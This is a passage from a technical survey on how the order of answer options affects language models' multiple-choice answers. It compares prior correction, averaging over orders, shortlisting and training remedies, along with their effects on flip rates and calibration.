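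Whether a question looks stable also depends on the set of orders. Ok and colleagues asked eight models four-option questions from four benchmarks in all 24 orders. Twelve sets of four orders, including the cyclic orders, put each answer option at each letter once and never include both an order and its reverse. The flip rate was between 37.5% and 38.7% on all twelve sets. But about one in ten of the questions that were stable under the cyclic orders flipped under any given other set. The overall flip rate is therefore a sound measure of a model, but calling a question stable means only that it was stable in the orders tried.

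*Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (Goliakova, Renard and colleagues, 2025) measured the share of answers that change across all possible orders, for ten models on 17 tasks, and tested how well smaller sets of orders predict it. For questions with K options, K orders predicted it very well, whether cyclic or random, but two random orders did much worse. The share itself still depends on how many orders are used. In the data from Ok and colleagues, the flip rate was 37.7% over the four cyclic orders and 47.2% over all 24.

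### Making the answer independent of the order supplied

If options are sorted alphabetically before the model sees them, the caller's order cannot affect the answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that sorting first and then rotating makes the whole set of prompts independent of the original list. Sorting picks one class of orders and always uses it. This is useful in software, where the order may come from a list of tools that someone edits. But sorting and asking once would also give a flip rate of zero under shuffling while leaving the letter prior unchanged, so a zero obtained this way is not evidence that the model's preferences have gone.

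IJev is an attempt to go further by averaging over several classes. It works as follows.

1. Score each option alone with a yes-or-no question, and sort the options by score.
2. Ask the question in all K rotations of that order, and compute the prior-corrected average.
3. Sort the options by the result and repeat, for 20 rounds.
4. Return the plain average of the 20 sets of probabilities.

No step of the method uses the caller's order, so shuffling the options cannot change a deterministic model's answer. Based on this proof, Zhang reports a flip rate of zero for all 25 combinations of model and benchmark, without rerunning the 20 rounds on shuffled lists. Accuracy, averaged over the benchmarks, was 0 to 1.8 points higher than with AnyJev, and calibration improved more clearly. But with 20 options the method needs 420 passes, and Qwen3-8B took 19 seconds to classify one newsgroup post, compared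 with 0.9 seconds for one cyclic average and 0.05 for a single pass.

The order had still not settled after 20 rounds, which is consistent with each class giving a somewhat different answer. Some of the movement may instead come from how IJev estimates its prior. For each rotation, it averages the letter probabilities over a batch of questions. Because IJev has sorted the options by plausibility, the model's top-ranked option is at the same letter for every question in a given rotation. As usual with a batch average over unbalanced questions, the estimate then counts some of the model's preference for that option as letter bias, and dividing by it lowers the option's probability. An average over 20 rounds also covers at most 20 of the roughly 10¹⁷ classes of a 20-option list.

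Huang and colleagues' method, Runoff, shortens the list of options before rotating it. It scores each option alone and keeps the fewest top options that together hold 99% of the score, with a minimum of three. It then asks the model to choose among these candidates once for each rotation of their ranked order. For K options and *m* candidates, the model reads K + *m*² options in total, compared with K² for cyclic averaging. With 20 options and three candidates, that is 29 instead of 400.

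The shortlist is reasonable because order rarely matters outside it. In at least 90% of the answer changes that Huang and colleagues examined, at least one of the two answers was among the top three options. With 20 options, Runoff averaged 73.8% accuracy on two open models, compared with 74.5% for cyclic averaging, and ran about three to four times as fast. It did worse on MMLU-Pro, where Gemma 4 12B scored 57.0% with Runoff and 60.1% with cyclic averaging, because a model that judges options one at a time more often drops the right answer when the question needs reasoning. Runoff saved no time with three to five options.

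Runoff's answers do not change when the list is shuffled, but like alphabetical sorting, it uses only one class of orders of the candidates. Three candidates have only two such classes, so asking in all six orders would cover both and increase the number of options the model reads from 29 to 38.

AnyJev also saves passes by reading widely spaced rotations first, since neighbouring rotations are nearly the same list, and stopping once the leading option is far enough ahead. On an 18-option question, it read 7.3 rotations on average and agreed with the full set on 98.7% of decisions. The stopping threshold and its error bound came from the same data, and with separate data the average rose to 10.6 rotations. Stopping early is suitable for picking an option but less so for estimating confidence, because an incomplete set of rotations leaves part of the letter prior in the probabilities.

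### Which orders to use

| Situation | Orders to use | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Two options | Both | There is only one class, so two passes remove all dependence on order |
| Three options | All six | Twice the cost of rotation, and both classes are covered |
| Four to ten options, confidence needed | A Williams set, or the cyclic orders | Both cancel the letter prior, and the Williams set also balances neighbours |
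| About 20 options, only the choice needed | A shortlist, or rotations with early stopping | Most of the order effect is among the leading options |
| One pass per question | The given order, with an estimated prior divided out | Removes the average letter preference but hardly changes the flip rate |
| Two passes per question | The given order and its reversal, after dividing out the prior | The prior correction reduces what reversal leaves |
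| Ranking models by sensitivity to order | K balanced orders | They predict the full flip rate well and cost far less |
| Finding fragile questions | All orders, on a small sample | A question may be stable in one set and flip in another |

The recommendation to use a Williams set is based on algebra. The twelve sets that Ok and colleagues compared don't include one, because a Williams set contains the reversal of each of its orders. Those twelve sets had nearly equal flip rates, so the benefit of a Williams set may be small. For an even number of options, it needs no more orders than rotation does, but for five options it needs ten orders and rotation needs five. Using all 120 orders of five options may still be worthwhile when accuracy matters more than compute. In *Hearing the Order* (2025), a majority vote over all orders was more accurate than one over the cyclic orders for models that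 answer questions about audio.

Memory can also limit the number of passes, and lowering the precision of the weights to allow more orders can then help, up to a point. Khan and colleagues found that two orders with 6-bit weights required reading 22% less weight data than one order at the full 16 bits, and raised the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B from 49.4% to 53.6%. Two orders with 4-bit weights required reading even less data, but accuracy fell to 40.4%. Both models in that study are very small, and the rounding method was the simplest available, so the point at which extra orders at lower precision stop helping will be different for other models.

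## Testing whether letter preference and content really separate

PriDe's averaging turns any set of letter probabilities into a letter prior and a content distribution, even when the model's probabilities don't factor that way. The results always look reasonable because each distribution sums to one, so a corrected distribution is not by itself evidence that the model has a letter preference independent of the contents. Testing for one requires predictions that could turn out wrong, and the factorization makes them only when there are more measurements than parameters to fit.

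### Counting measurements against parameters

Each order of K options yields K letter probabilities that sum to one, which leaves K − 1 free log ratios, such as log(P(B)/P(A)). The factorization fits these ratios with K − 1 free parameters in the letter prior and another K − 1 in the content distribution.

| Options | Orders | Log ratios measured | Parameters | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Both | 2 | 2 | 0 |
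| 3 | 3 cyclic | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 cyclic | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | All 24 | 72 | 6 | 66 |
| 10 | 10 cyclic | 90 | 18 | 72 |

The surplus is the number of ways the data can depart from the factorization. For cyclic orders it equals (K − 1)(K − 2), which is zero for two options. With two options, let *u* be the log ratio of A to B in one order and *v* the log ratio in the other. Then (*u* + *v*)/2 gives the letter prior and (*u* − *v*)/2 gives the content distribution. Together they reproduce both measurements exactly, so even a model that assigned its probabilities at random would fit.

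Two-option questions can test whether the prior stays the same from one question to the next. In the earlier example, the model put 0.903 on A in one order and 0.368 in the other, which implies a prior of 0.70 for A. If the same model put 0.6 and 0.2 on A for a different question, the implied prior for A would be 0.38. Each question can be fitted exactly on its own, but no single prior fits both. N questions with one shared prior give 2N log ratios and N + 1 parameters, so the test becomes stricter as questions are added.

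### What a poor fit looks like

In the three-option example of an interaction, *y* gains 1.5 in log score whenever it directly follows *x*. Averaging over the rotations *xyz*, *yzx* and *zxy* gives *y* a content probability of 0.58 instead of 0.33. It also gives a letter prior of 0.23 for A and 0.38 each for B and C, although this model has no letter preference. The fitted values can then be used to predict the model's answer in each order.

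| Order | Measured probability of *y* | Predicted by the fitted factorization |
|---|---|---|
| *xyz* | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| *yzx* | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| *zxy* | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The predictions are off by 6 to 12 points. Without this comparison, we could not tell from the corrected distribution that part of the order effect had been counted as an advantage for *y* and the rest as a letter prior.

An open model's probabilities contain no sampling noise, so any misfit larger than rounding error is a real departure from the factorization. Models are unlikely to fit exactly, so it is useful to measure how large the misfit is. If the probabilities are estimated from 100 sampled answers, chance adds some misfit too.

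The experiments below test the factorization indirectly, by checking whether corrections based on it make a model's answers agree when the options are reordered. The answers can disagree for different reasons, which the two main corrections handle differently.

| Source of the order effect | Dividing by one prior for all questions | Averaging log probabilities over all rotations |
|---|---|---|
| One letter preference, the same on every question | Removes it | Removes it |
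| A letter preference that varies between questions | Leaves the variation | Removes it |
| An interaction between contents and their order | Leaves it | Dilutes it |

### Dividing out one prior

If a single letter preference caused all the dependence on order, dividing it out would make each question's answers agree across orderings, so the flip rate would fall to zero. In tests by Ok and colleagues, PriDe narrowed the placement range and reduced the skew by about a third, but the flip rate stayed the same.

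Although the flip rate was unchanged overall, PriDe stopped 3.5% of questions from flipping and caused another 2.7% to start. Its main effect was on which letters the model chose. The share of answers to flipping questions that fell on the letter the prior favoured most dropped from 34.9% to 22.8%, close to the 25% expected from an even split among four options. Where PriDe made the overall spread of answers more even, the reduced skew in answers to flipping questions typically accounted for 96% of the improvement.

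This pattern does not depend on using rotations. Ok and colleagues repeated the comparison with some of the models they had run in all 24 orders of four options. The uncorrected flip rate for these models was about 45%. On the rotations and eleven other balanced sets of four orders, PriDe changed the flip rate by less than half a point but narrowed the placement range by 16 to 18 points.

Ok and colleagues' results with the scrambled prior, which had lowered accuracy, also show that PriDe does more than disturb the probabilities. In this experiment, which also included two-option tests, the true prior lowered the skew by 36%, while the scrambled prior raised it by 34%. The flip rate fell by 2% with the true prior and rose by 7% with the scrambled one.

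Ok and colleagues also checked whether PriDe works when the factorization's assumption about letters is true by construction. They re-estimated the priors using the artificial letter preferences from their MMLU test of reversal, each with a typical size of one logit. The preferences took four forms: for earlier letters over later ones, for alternate letters, for the outer letters over the inner ones, and for A alone. PriDe largely removed the effect of each on the placement range. They point out that this shows how PriDe handles such preferences, not that models' own preferences add a fixed amount to each letter. It does mean that PriDe would have largely removed a fixed preference of ordinary size.

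Combining each order with its reversal stopped 15.9% of questions from flipping and caused only 0.9% to start, although about two in five of those that stopped settled on a wrong answer. It also made comparisons between models more reliable. Rotating the options changed which of two models scored higher in 15.4% of the pairs compared. PriDe left this figure unchanged, and reversal lowered it to 10.6%. A pair of reversed orders cancels only part of a letter preference, but averaging two readings reduces any variation that differs between them, whatever produces it. The drop in flips therefore suggests that most of them have a cause other than letter preference.

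### Why the flips remain

Ok and colleagues suggest that questions may still flip after PriDe because the estimated prior is inaccurate, because the letter preference differs from question to question, or because the model departs from the factorization in some other way. Their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

For an open model, inaccurate estimation is hard to treat as an independent explanation. If the same prior applied to every question, asking a single question in all its rotations would recover that prior exactly, and a 5% sample would have no error. A small sample can mislead only if the estimates differ between questions, which means that letter preferences vary or the factorization fails in some other way.

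Rotation can separate the two remaining explanations, because a log average over all rotations cancels whatever letter preference the model has on that question. If varying preferences fully explained the order effect, reversing the list after full rotation would change no answers. In the AnyJev experiments by Zhang and colleagues, it still changed about 14% and 18% of answers on the two 20-option tasks. Interactions therefore account for a considerable part of the order effect there.

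Rotation removed 58% of the answer changes in one task and 45% in the other. Letter preferences must have caused a smaller share than that in each task, because rotation weakens interactions as well as cancelling preferences.

### Prior correction against order averaging in decision models

Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) compare the two corrections most directly in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*. They asked each question in K balanced orders and compared average accuracy with worst-case accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly in every order. Jev averaged 81.3% on MMLU-Pro but answered only 69.8% of the questions correctly in every order, a gap of 11.5 points. All ten released decision models they tested had lower worst-case than average accuracy, and on MMLU-Pro the gap ranged from 13.5% to 64.2% of a model's average accuracy.

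Only questions that the model answers correctly in some option orders and incorrectly in others contribute to this gap, so it behaves more like a flip rate than like the skew. The gap also tends to grow with the number of options, partly because longer lists have more orders in which the model can fail.

To compare remedies fairly, Liu and colleagues trained a baseline decision model from Qwen3-1.7B on 891,107 questions. The model scores a marker at the end of each option and uses no letters, so here PriDe estimates and removes a preference for positions in the list. The table gives the gap between average and worst-case accuracy in percentage points. The third column is 5% of each dataset, the share used to estimate the prior.

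| Dataset | Options | Questions behind the prior | Baseline | PriDe | Average of eight random orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 4 | about 58 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| MMLU | 4 | about 95 | 9.1 | 9.3 | 2.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | up to 10 | about 83 | 17.1 | 17.8 | 7.8 |
| Mind2Web (web navigation) | 10 | about 106 | 12.3 | 11.9 | 4.4 |
| MASSIVE (requests to a voice assistant) | 60 | 10 | 11.0 | 15.2 | 2.8 |
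| BANKING77 (bank enquiries) | 77 | 15 | 7.9 | 11.4 | 2.3 |
| CLINC150 (requests to an assistant) | 151 | 10 | 10.7 | 16.9 | 3.3 |
| Average | | | 10.4 | 12.5 | 3.5 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the baseline's sensitivity comes mainly from effects specific to each question, which a correction shared by all questions cannot remove. PriDe widened the gap on average, while averaging over eight orders removed two thirds of it.

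However, the average overstates the harm from PriDe. Nearly all of the increase comes from the three intent datasets, where Liu and colleagues had only 10 or 15 questions to estimate preferences for 60 to 151 places. They consider these priors noisy, and another of their experiments supports this. When they cut the CLINC150 lists to ten options and kept the same questions, PriDe left the gap at 0.4 points. It made the gap clearly worse only with 50 or more options.

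Small samples cannot explain the results on the other four datasets, where the gap averaged 10.9 points without correction, 11.0 with PriDe and 4.1 with eight random orders. The priors are noisy only if different questions give different estimates, so the noise is itself a sign that the preference varied between questions.

The baseline's training is a more serious limitation. Liu and colleagues shuffled the options in the training data so that correct answers were spread evenly across positions. A model trained on such data has little reason to prefer one position, so PriDe may have had almost nothing to remove. The result is good evidence about decision models trained on shuffled options, but weaker evidence about ordinary language models, in which PriDe had a substantial preference to remove. All the remedies were also tested on one small model family.

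They also gave each answer position its own temperature, fitted using the correct answers, which left the gap at 10.4 points. This test adds little, because a temperature multiplies log probabilities, whereas a letter preference adds to them. Training for a second epoch with the options in new orders reduced the gap only to 9.8 points, which is consistent with general position preferences not being the main problem.

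On MMLU-Pro, averaging over all the rotations reduced the gap from 17.1 points to 8.7, or to 8.8 with AnyJev's rule, which averages logarithms and also divides by a prior. If the baseline's only fault were a preference for certain positions, even one that changed with every question, a log average over the rotations would have closed the gap. About half of it remained, so at least that much seems to come from interactions. Eight random orders left a slightly smaller gap of 7.8 points, probably because they also change which options are next to each other.

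### Adding a prior to rotation

In the AnyJev report, Zhang and colleagues found that adding a fixed prior on top of full rotation lowered accuracy on a mixed set of 46,320 decisions, though it should make no difference. The set contains choices among 2 to 10 options, yes/no questions, and ratings on an ordered scale. The table shows accuracy in percent for Qwen3.5-9B. The batch prior comes from the model's average scores over the test questions, and the content-free prior from three inputs without content.

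| Readout | All | Choices | Yes/no | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One order, no correction | 67.9 | 67.5 | 81.2 | 45.0 |
| Rotations, no prior | 68.0 | 67.7 | 81.4 | 45.0 |
| Rotations and batch prior, strength 0.75 | 65.0 | 66.4 | 74.6 | 45.5 |
| Rotations and batch prior, full strength | 62.2 | 63.7 | 70.7 | 44.4 |
| Rotations and content-free prior, strength 0.5 | 64.5 | 69.4 | 71.9 | 42.0 |

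Rotation without a prior gave the best overall accuracy. It was also best for Qwen3-32B, which scored 67.6% without the prior and 65.6% with the batch prior at strength 0.75.

Most of the loss was on yes/no questions, and the way Zhang and colleagues applied the prior suggests why. They first averaged over the rotations, which removes a fixed letter preference, and then subtracted each option's average score over many cases of the same question. That average still reflects how often the model favours a particular answer, such as "yes". Favouring one answer is often right on the yes/no part, where always giving the most common answer to each question would score 73.6%. Subtracting the average therefore reduced the model's knowledge of the usual answer as if it were bias.

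The same explanation can account for an opposite result on a two-option task about detecting attempts to hijack a model's instructions. Adding the prior raised average accuracy from 73.3% to 76.2%, even though reading both orders had already reduced the flip rate to zero, so a letter preference can't explain the gain. More likely, the models leaned too far towards one of the two answers, and the prior happened to correct it.

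These results say little about whether letter preferences can be separated from content, because the prior was no longer measuring a letter preference.

### An improvement on one measure and not on another

PriDe also looks better or worse depending on the measure. Guda and colleagues tested it on three models with about 3 billion parameters and four datasets. They report that PriDe lowered RStd by an average of 24% but raised their own metric, the variance of each content's probability across option orders, by 188%. It also increased the difference between the distribution of chosen letters and that of the answer key by 43%. Lower RStd with higher variance would mean that errors were spread more evenly over the letters while confidence in each content became less stable.

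The detailed results make this hard to rely on. RStd rose under PriDe for nine of the twelve pairs of model and dataset, which does not fit an average fall of 24%. The variance rose for eleven of the twelve, which matches the reported direction, but some of its values look impossible. For Qwen2.5-3B on ARC, the variance after PriDe is 0.163, while accuracy is 80% and almost the same in every option order. With four options, a model that is right 80% of the time cannot have an average variance above about 0.1, because the correct content must usually have the highest probability. Either the variance or the accuracy is wrong, or the variance measures something different after the correction.

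Ok and colleagues provide better evidence that a correction can improve RStd without making a model more consistent. They computed RStd with balanced orders and found that PriDe and reversal both lowered it from 0.064 to 0.036, but only reversal reduced the flip rate by much.

### Which part separates

The part of the order effect that can be separated from content is the letter preference a model shows on average over many questions. In ordinary language models, a small sample of questions is enough to estimate this preference, and dividing by the estimate spreads the answers more evenly across letters. The average preference mostly doesn't explain which questions get a different answer when the options are reordered, and no correction shared by all questions has had much effect on which ones do. In decision models trained on shuffled options, the average preference may be too small to be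 worth removing.

Dividing out the average preference can still improve a confidence without affecting the flip rate. How much it helps on a particular question depends on how well the factorization fits that question.

With three or more options, a researcher who has asked the question in all its rotations can check the fit without running the model again. The researcher estimates the question's own prior and content distribution, uses them to predict each letter probability, and compares the predictions with the measurements. If they agree to within a point or two, a letter preference accounts for nearly all the changes across those rotations. If they differ by 12 points, as in the three-option example, the corrected number depends partly on which orders were chosen. A good fit covers only the orders tried, so a reversed list may still give a different result.

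## Checking the corrected confidence against accuracy and against other readouts

A model can fit the factorization perfectly and still have confidence that doesn't match its accuracy. For example, it might have no letter preference, give each answer it picks a confidence of 0.95, and get a third of them wrong. Detecting this requires the correct answers, which prior correction and order averaging do not use.

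### Scoring a confidence

If a model is calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.7 are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model falls short of this. It groups the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\right|$$

Here *n*<sub>b</sub> is the number of answers in bin *b*, N is the total, and acc<sub>b</sub> and conf<sub>b</sub> are the accuracy and mean confidence in that bin. Unlike ECE, which uses only the top probability on each question, the Brier score uses the whole distribution. It is the sum of (*p*(*c*) − *y*(*c*))² over the options, averaged over the questions, where *y*(*c*) is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. It ranges from 0, for a model that is always certain and right, to 2, for one that is always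 certain and wrong.

Unlike those two scores, AUROC isolates how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 means confidence separates them no better than chance.

The three invented models below each answer ten two-option questions and get eight right.

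| Model | Confidence | Right answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.8 on all ten | 8 of 10 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.5 |
| Q | 1.0 on all ten | 8 of 10 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| R | 1.0 on five, 0.6 on five | 5 of 5, then 3 of 5 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.81 |

P and R are both calibrated, but only R's confidence would help someone decide which answers to send to a person for review.

A letter prior can cause miscalibration by itself. In the earlier two-option example, an answer with a content probability of 0.8 received a confidence of 0.903 when it was listed as A and 0.632 when it was listed as B, so at least one of these values must be wrong, whatever the true success rate is.

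### Confidence after order averaging

The clearest figures come from Khan and colleagues' tests on two small models. The table compares one answer order with the plain average of four cyclic orders, for 16-bit and 4-bit weights.

| Model | Orders | Mean confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, 16-bit | 1 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| | 4 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.72 |
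| Qwen3-0.6B, 4-bit | 1 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| | 4 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 16-bit | 1 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.78 |
| | 4 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 4-bit | 1 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| | 4 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.78 |

Averaging cut the calibration error by at least two thirds in every row. Much of the gain comes from lower confidence on the questions where the single reading was least reliable, because no option can keep a high average when the orders disagree. The ranking of answers by confidence also improved, but AUROC rose by only a few points except in the 4-bit version of the smaller model. That model had answered A on most questions, so its confidence largely reflected a preference for the letter. Averaging left it underconfident, with a mean confidence of 0.39 for answers that were right 48% of the time.

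Confidence can also have a low ECE and still be nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. With 3-bit weights, the smaller model was right 26% of the time, about what guessing gives. Averaging cut its ECE from 0.51 to 0.05, but its AUROC was 0.52. The averaged probabilities were nearly equal across the options, so they were well calibrated for a model that was guessing.

### A drop that is too large

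Zheng and colleagues report a much bigger effect. On MMLU, the mean top probability of llama-2-chat-70B was 0.810 in the default order (59.4% accuracy), 0.795 after PriDe (60.2%) and 0.378 after averaging over the cyclic orders (62.1%). PriDe left the model about 19 points overconfident, which is unsurprising, since dividing by a prior raises the confidence at some letters and lowers it at others. Taken literally, the 0.378 means that averaging turned an overconfidence of 22 points into an underconfidence of 24.

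That is hard to reconcile with other numbers in the same study, which defines the average as the plain mean of each answer content's probabilities across the four rotations. Averaging left the answer unchanged on 77.6% of questions, and the reported confidences imply a mean confidence of about 0.85 on those questions in the default order. So the answer chosen after averaging had a mean probability of at least 0.776 × 0.85 = 0.66 in the default order, even if its probability was zero wherever the answer changed. Unless the other three rotations were very different from the default, the average over all four must also be at least about 0.66.

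The discrepancy could come from applying a softmax to the averaged probabilities as if they were logits. A softmax over four probabilities cannot exceed 0.475, and the reported values for all 20 models lie between 0.251 and 0.408. An average of 0.70 on one option and 0.10 on each of the others would become 0.378. This is a guess from the published numbers, and only the code could confirm it. If the true value is near 0.70, llama-2-chat-70B is about 8 points overconfident, close to what Khan and colleagues found for the 16-bit Qwen3-1.7B. The 0.378 is best left out of any estimate of how much averaging lowers confidence.

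### How much error remains

Order averaging does not remove all overconfidence. Zhang compared IJev, a method that averages over 20 successive rounds of rotations, with one prior-corrected cyclic average. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on MMLU-Pro. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability assigned to the correct option, so confident mistakes raise it most.

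| Readout | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One order | 44.5% | 0.47 | 0.99 | 5.89 |
| One cyclic average with prior correction | 50.4% | 0.37 | 0.84 | 3.98 |
| 20 rounds, averaged by logarithms | 52.3% | 0.31 | 0.78 | 3.25 |
| 20 rounds, plain average | 51.9% | 0.24 | 0.74 | 2.77 |

A single cyclic average removed about a fifth of the expected calibration error (ECE). It sometimes did not help, and for Phi-3.5-mini on newsgroup posts it raised the ECE from 0.31 to 0.33. The plain average over 20 rounds removed about half of the error and had a lower ECE than the single cyclic average for all 25 pairs of model and benchmark. Its ECE was still between 0.19 and 0.31 on four of the five benchmarks.

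The remaining error is consistent with the earlier finding that decision models overstate their probabilities even when they choose well. If labelled questions are available, fitting a temperature can reduce this error. The temperature should be fitted after the order correction, because the correction changes the model's measured confidence.

### The same answer with different confidence

The last two rows of the table differ only in how IJev combines its rounds, and their accuracy is nearly the same. In the earlier two-option example, both methods also favored the same answer, with a plain average of 0.767 and a rescaled geometric mean of 0.8. For the 4-bit models, Khan and colleagues found that accuracy differed by at most 0.1 points between the two kinds of average.

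The choice between the geometric mean and the plain average depends on the purpose. If the factorization holds, the geometric mean gives the content probability. But that is only what the model would report without its letter preference, and the model may be overconfident about the contents as well. The plain average pulls the confidence towards the middle whenever the orders disagree, which happens to offset some of that overconfidence. If the confidence should match the success rate, the geometric mean followed by a fitted temperature is more principled, and the plain average is a reasonable fallback when there are no labelled questions to fit the temperature on.

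### Readouts without letters

Another way to check a corrected answer is to compare it with one obtained without option letters. Hanna and Feng tried several readouts without option letters on the 1,140 MMLU questions from their flip-rate comparison. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Readout | GPT-4.1 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter, answered directly | 81.8 | 84.5 | 74.3 | 59.1 |
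| Each option scored alone | 82.5 | 85.9 | 67.5 | 55.9 |
| Free answer, options hidden, matched by the model | 81.6 | 83.1 | 68.5 | 59.4 |
| Free answer, options hidden, matched by text similarity | 46.7 | 44.7 | 40.7 | 37.4 |
| Free answer, options visible, matched by text similarity | 83.4 | 86.2 | 59.2 | 59.0 |

In another readout, the model scores each option alone from 0 to 100, and the highest-scoring option becomes its answer. On the 78 questions with an option such as "all of the above", this readout trailed the direct letter answer by 12 to 23 points, because the model judged that option without seeing the others. On the remaining questions, it beat the letter answer by two to three points for GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 but was clearly worse for Qwen2.5-7B.

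The scores are also coarse. At least 99% of the scores from GPT-4.1 mini, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were multiples of five, so top scores often tied. For about a fifth of the questions, the tie-breaking rule decided whether Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were right. Depending on how ties were broken, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy could have been anywhere from 59.6% to 78.3%. This coarseness also makes the score a weak measure of confidence, and scores for competing options need not add up to 100. Reading the probability of "yes" for each option, as IJev does to choose its starting order, avoids most ties, but the model still judges each option without seeing the others.

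The model can also avoid letters by answering in its own words. If it never sees the options and a fixed similarity rule matches its answer to one of them, option order cannot matter, and the flip rate was zero. This method also had the lowest accuracy in the table. Hanna and Feng suggest that answers written without the options are often worded too differently for the rule to match. Showing the model the options first restored most of the accuracy but also brought back the order effect. Using the model as the matcher brought back an order effect too. GPT-4.1 mini's final choice flipped on 12.6% of questions, although its free answer stayed the same and only the matching step saw the options reordered.

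Text likelihood, a third alternative, scores each option by the probabilities the model gives to the tokens of its text. Zheng and colleagues used it in their test without letters, dividing each score by the option's length so that long options were not penalised for being long. Without worked examples, average accuracy fell by 2.1 points on MMLU, 2.9 on ARC and 7.0 on CommonsenseQA, where llama-2-chat-70B dropped from 74.6% to 56.2%. With five examples, average accuracy rose by 1.2, 1.6 and 4.0 points respectively.

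These scores are hard to use as confidences. Once divided by length, they are no longer probabilities of the texts, so turning them into a distribution requires choosing a scale. They also reflect how common an option's wording is. If a corrected letter answer agreed with one of these readouts, that would be mild evidence that both track the content, which matters for the question of belief.

### Keeping the options apart inside the network

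Tree attention removes the effect of option order without asking separate questions. Like Laya's parallel layout, it gives every option the same starting position and keeps the options from influencing one another. Each option's tokens can attend only to the question and to earlier tokens of the same option. A final read-out token attends to all the options, and the model scores each option by comparing that token's state with the state at the option's end.

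Liu and colleagues tested this on the baseline decision model they used to compare remedies. The table gives the average over their seven datasets, the gap between average and worst-case accuracy, and the median time per question on the dataset with 151 options.

| Method | Average accuracy | Gap to worst case | Median time, 151 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 67.9% | 10.4 points | 41 ms |
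| Tree attention, used in training | 67.9% | 0 | 44 ms |
| Options encoded without the question | 60.5% | 0 | 170 ms |
| Shortlist, then rotations (Runoff) | 68.5% | 0 | 2,768 ms |

Tree attention matched the baseline's accuracy, with small losses on some datasets and gains on others. Training took about 1.2 times as long per step. Adding the mask to the trained baseline, with no further training, lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. Encoding each option without the question or the other options lowered it far more, especially on negated questions ("which is NOT ..."), where accuracy was 44.4% compared with the baseline's 68.0%. Encoding an option apparently requires the question but depends much less on the other options.

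This seems to contradict the AnyJev experiment in which hiding the options from one another cut Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 63.3% to 9.2%. The difference probably comes from the readout. AnyJev used an ordinary language model that had learned to produce the right letter with all the options visible. Liu and colleagues' baseline had learned to score each option at the end of that option, so the mask affected it much less.

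Tree attention removes interactions between neighbouring options as well as preferences for a position. It would not remove a preference for an identifier printed beside an option, and that preference partly survived in Laya's parallel layout. Liu and colleagues' metrics all depend only on which answer the model chooses, so the result does not show whether the probabilities are calibrated.

### Training a model to agree with itself

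Training can also push a model towards the same answer in every option order without changing its architecture. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) did this with reinforcement learning in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*. Their method, PA-GRPO, builds on a technique in which a model learns from how each answer's reward compares with a group average. PA-GRPO forms the group from several orders of the same question, so each answer is judged relative to the model's answers in the other orders. A second part of the reward encourages the same decision in every order. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, Qwen3-8B's "consistent accuracy" rose from 46.6% to 56.7%. They also report slight declines on a few other measures.

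Rewarding consistency alone would also favour a model that is wrong in the same way every time, so training needs to reward correct answers too. *AudioJev* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the same principle to probabilities when training a decision model that takes audio recordings as input. Each training question appeared in two orders, with every option in a different position the second time. The model was trained to give the correct answer in both orders, with a penalty that grew with the difference between the two probability distributions after the options were matched by content.

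Compared with training on one order per question, the training reduced the difference between distributions under random reordering by 44% on one audio benchmark, MMAU, and by 60% on another, MMAR. The flip rate, which is how often reordering changes the chosen answer, fell much less, from 14.1% to 13.1% on MMAU and from 18.2% to 15.4% on MMAR. Accuracy was about half a point lower on both. Reordering could still change the answer on most questions where the top options had similar probabilities.

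Lv and colleagues distinguish this property, which they call order calibration, from calibration in the usual sense. They note that flatter distributions differ less between orders even when the decisions are no better, so a smaller difference needs checking against accuracy and the top probability. A model trained this way can still be overconfident, and they suggest fitting a temperature afterwards.

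### When there are no probabilities to read

Letter probabilities are unavailable for commercial models that return only text, and for models that reason at length before answering, they may exist but measure the wrong thing. Once a model has written that the radiator must give off heat, the letter beside "heat" will usually get a probability close to one. That probability is conditional on the reasoning the model wrote, which another run might not reproduce.

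Sampling is the alternative. Ask the question N times, each time with fresh reasoning and a random order of the options, convert each answer from its letter to its content, and count. The share of answers that fall on a content *c* estimates

$$s(c) = \frac{1}{K!}\sum_{\pi} P_\pi(\text{the model answers } c)$$

where each term already includes every line of reasoning the model might have written in the order π, weighted by its probability. This is a plain average over orders. If the model has a strong letter preference, *s* is therefore pulled towards the middle in the way that a plain average of letter probabilities is. Averaging logarithms is not a practical repair, because sampled counts often contain zeros.

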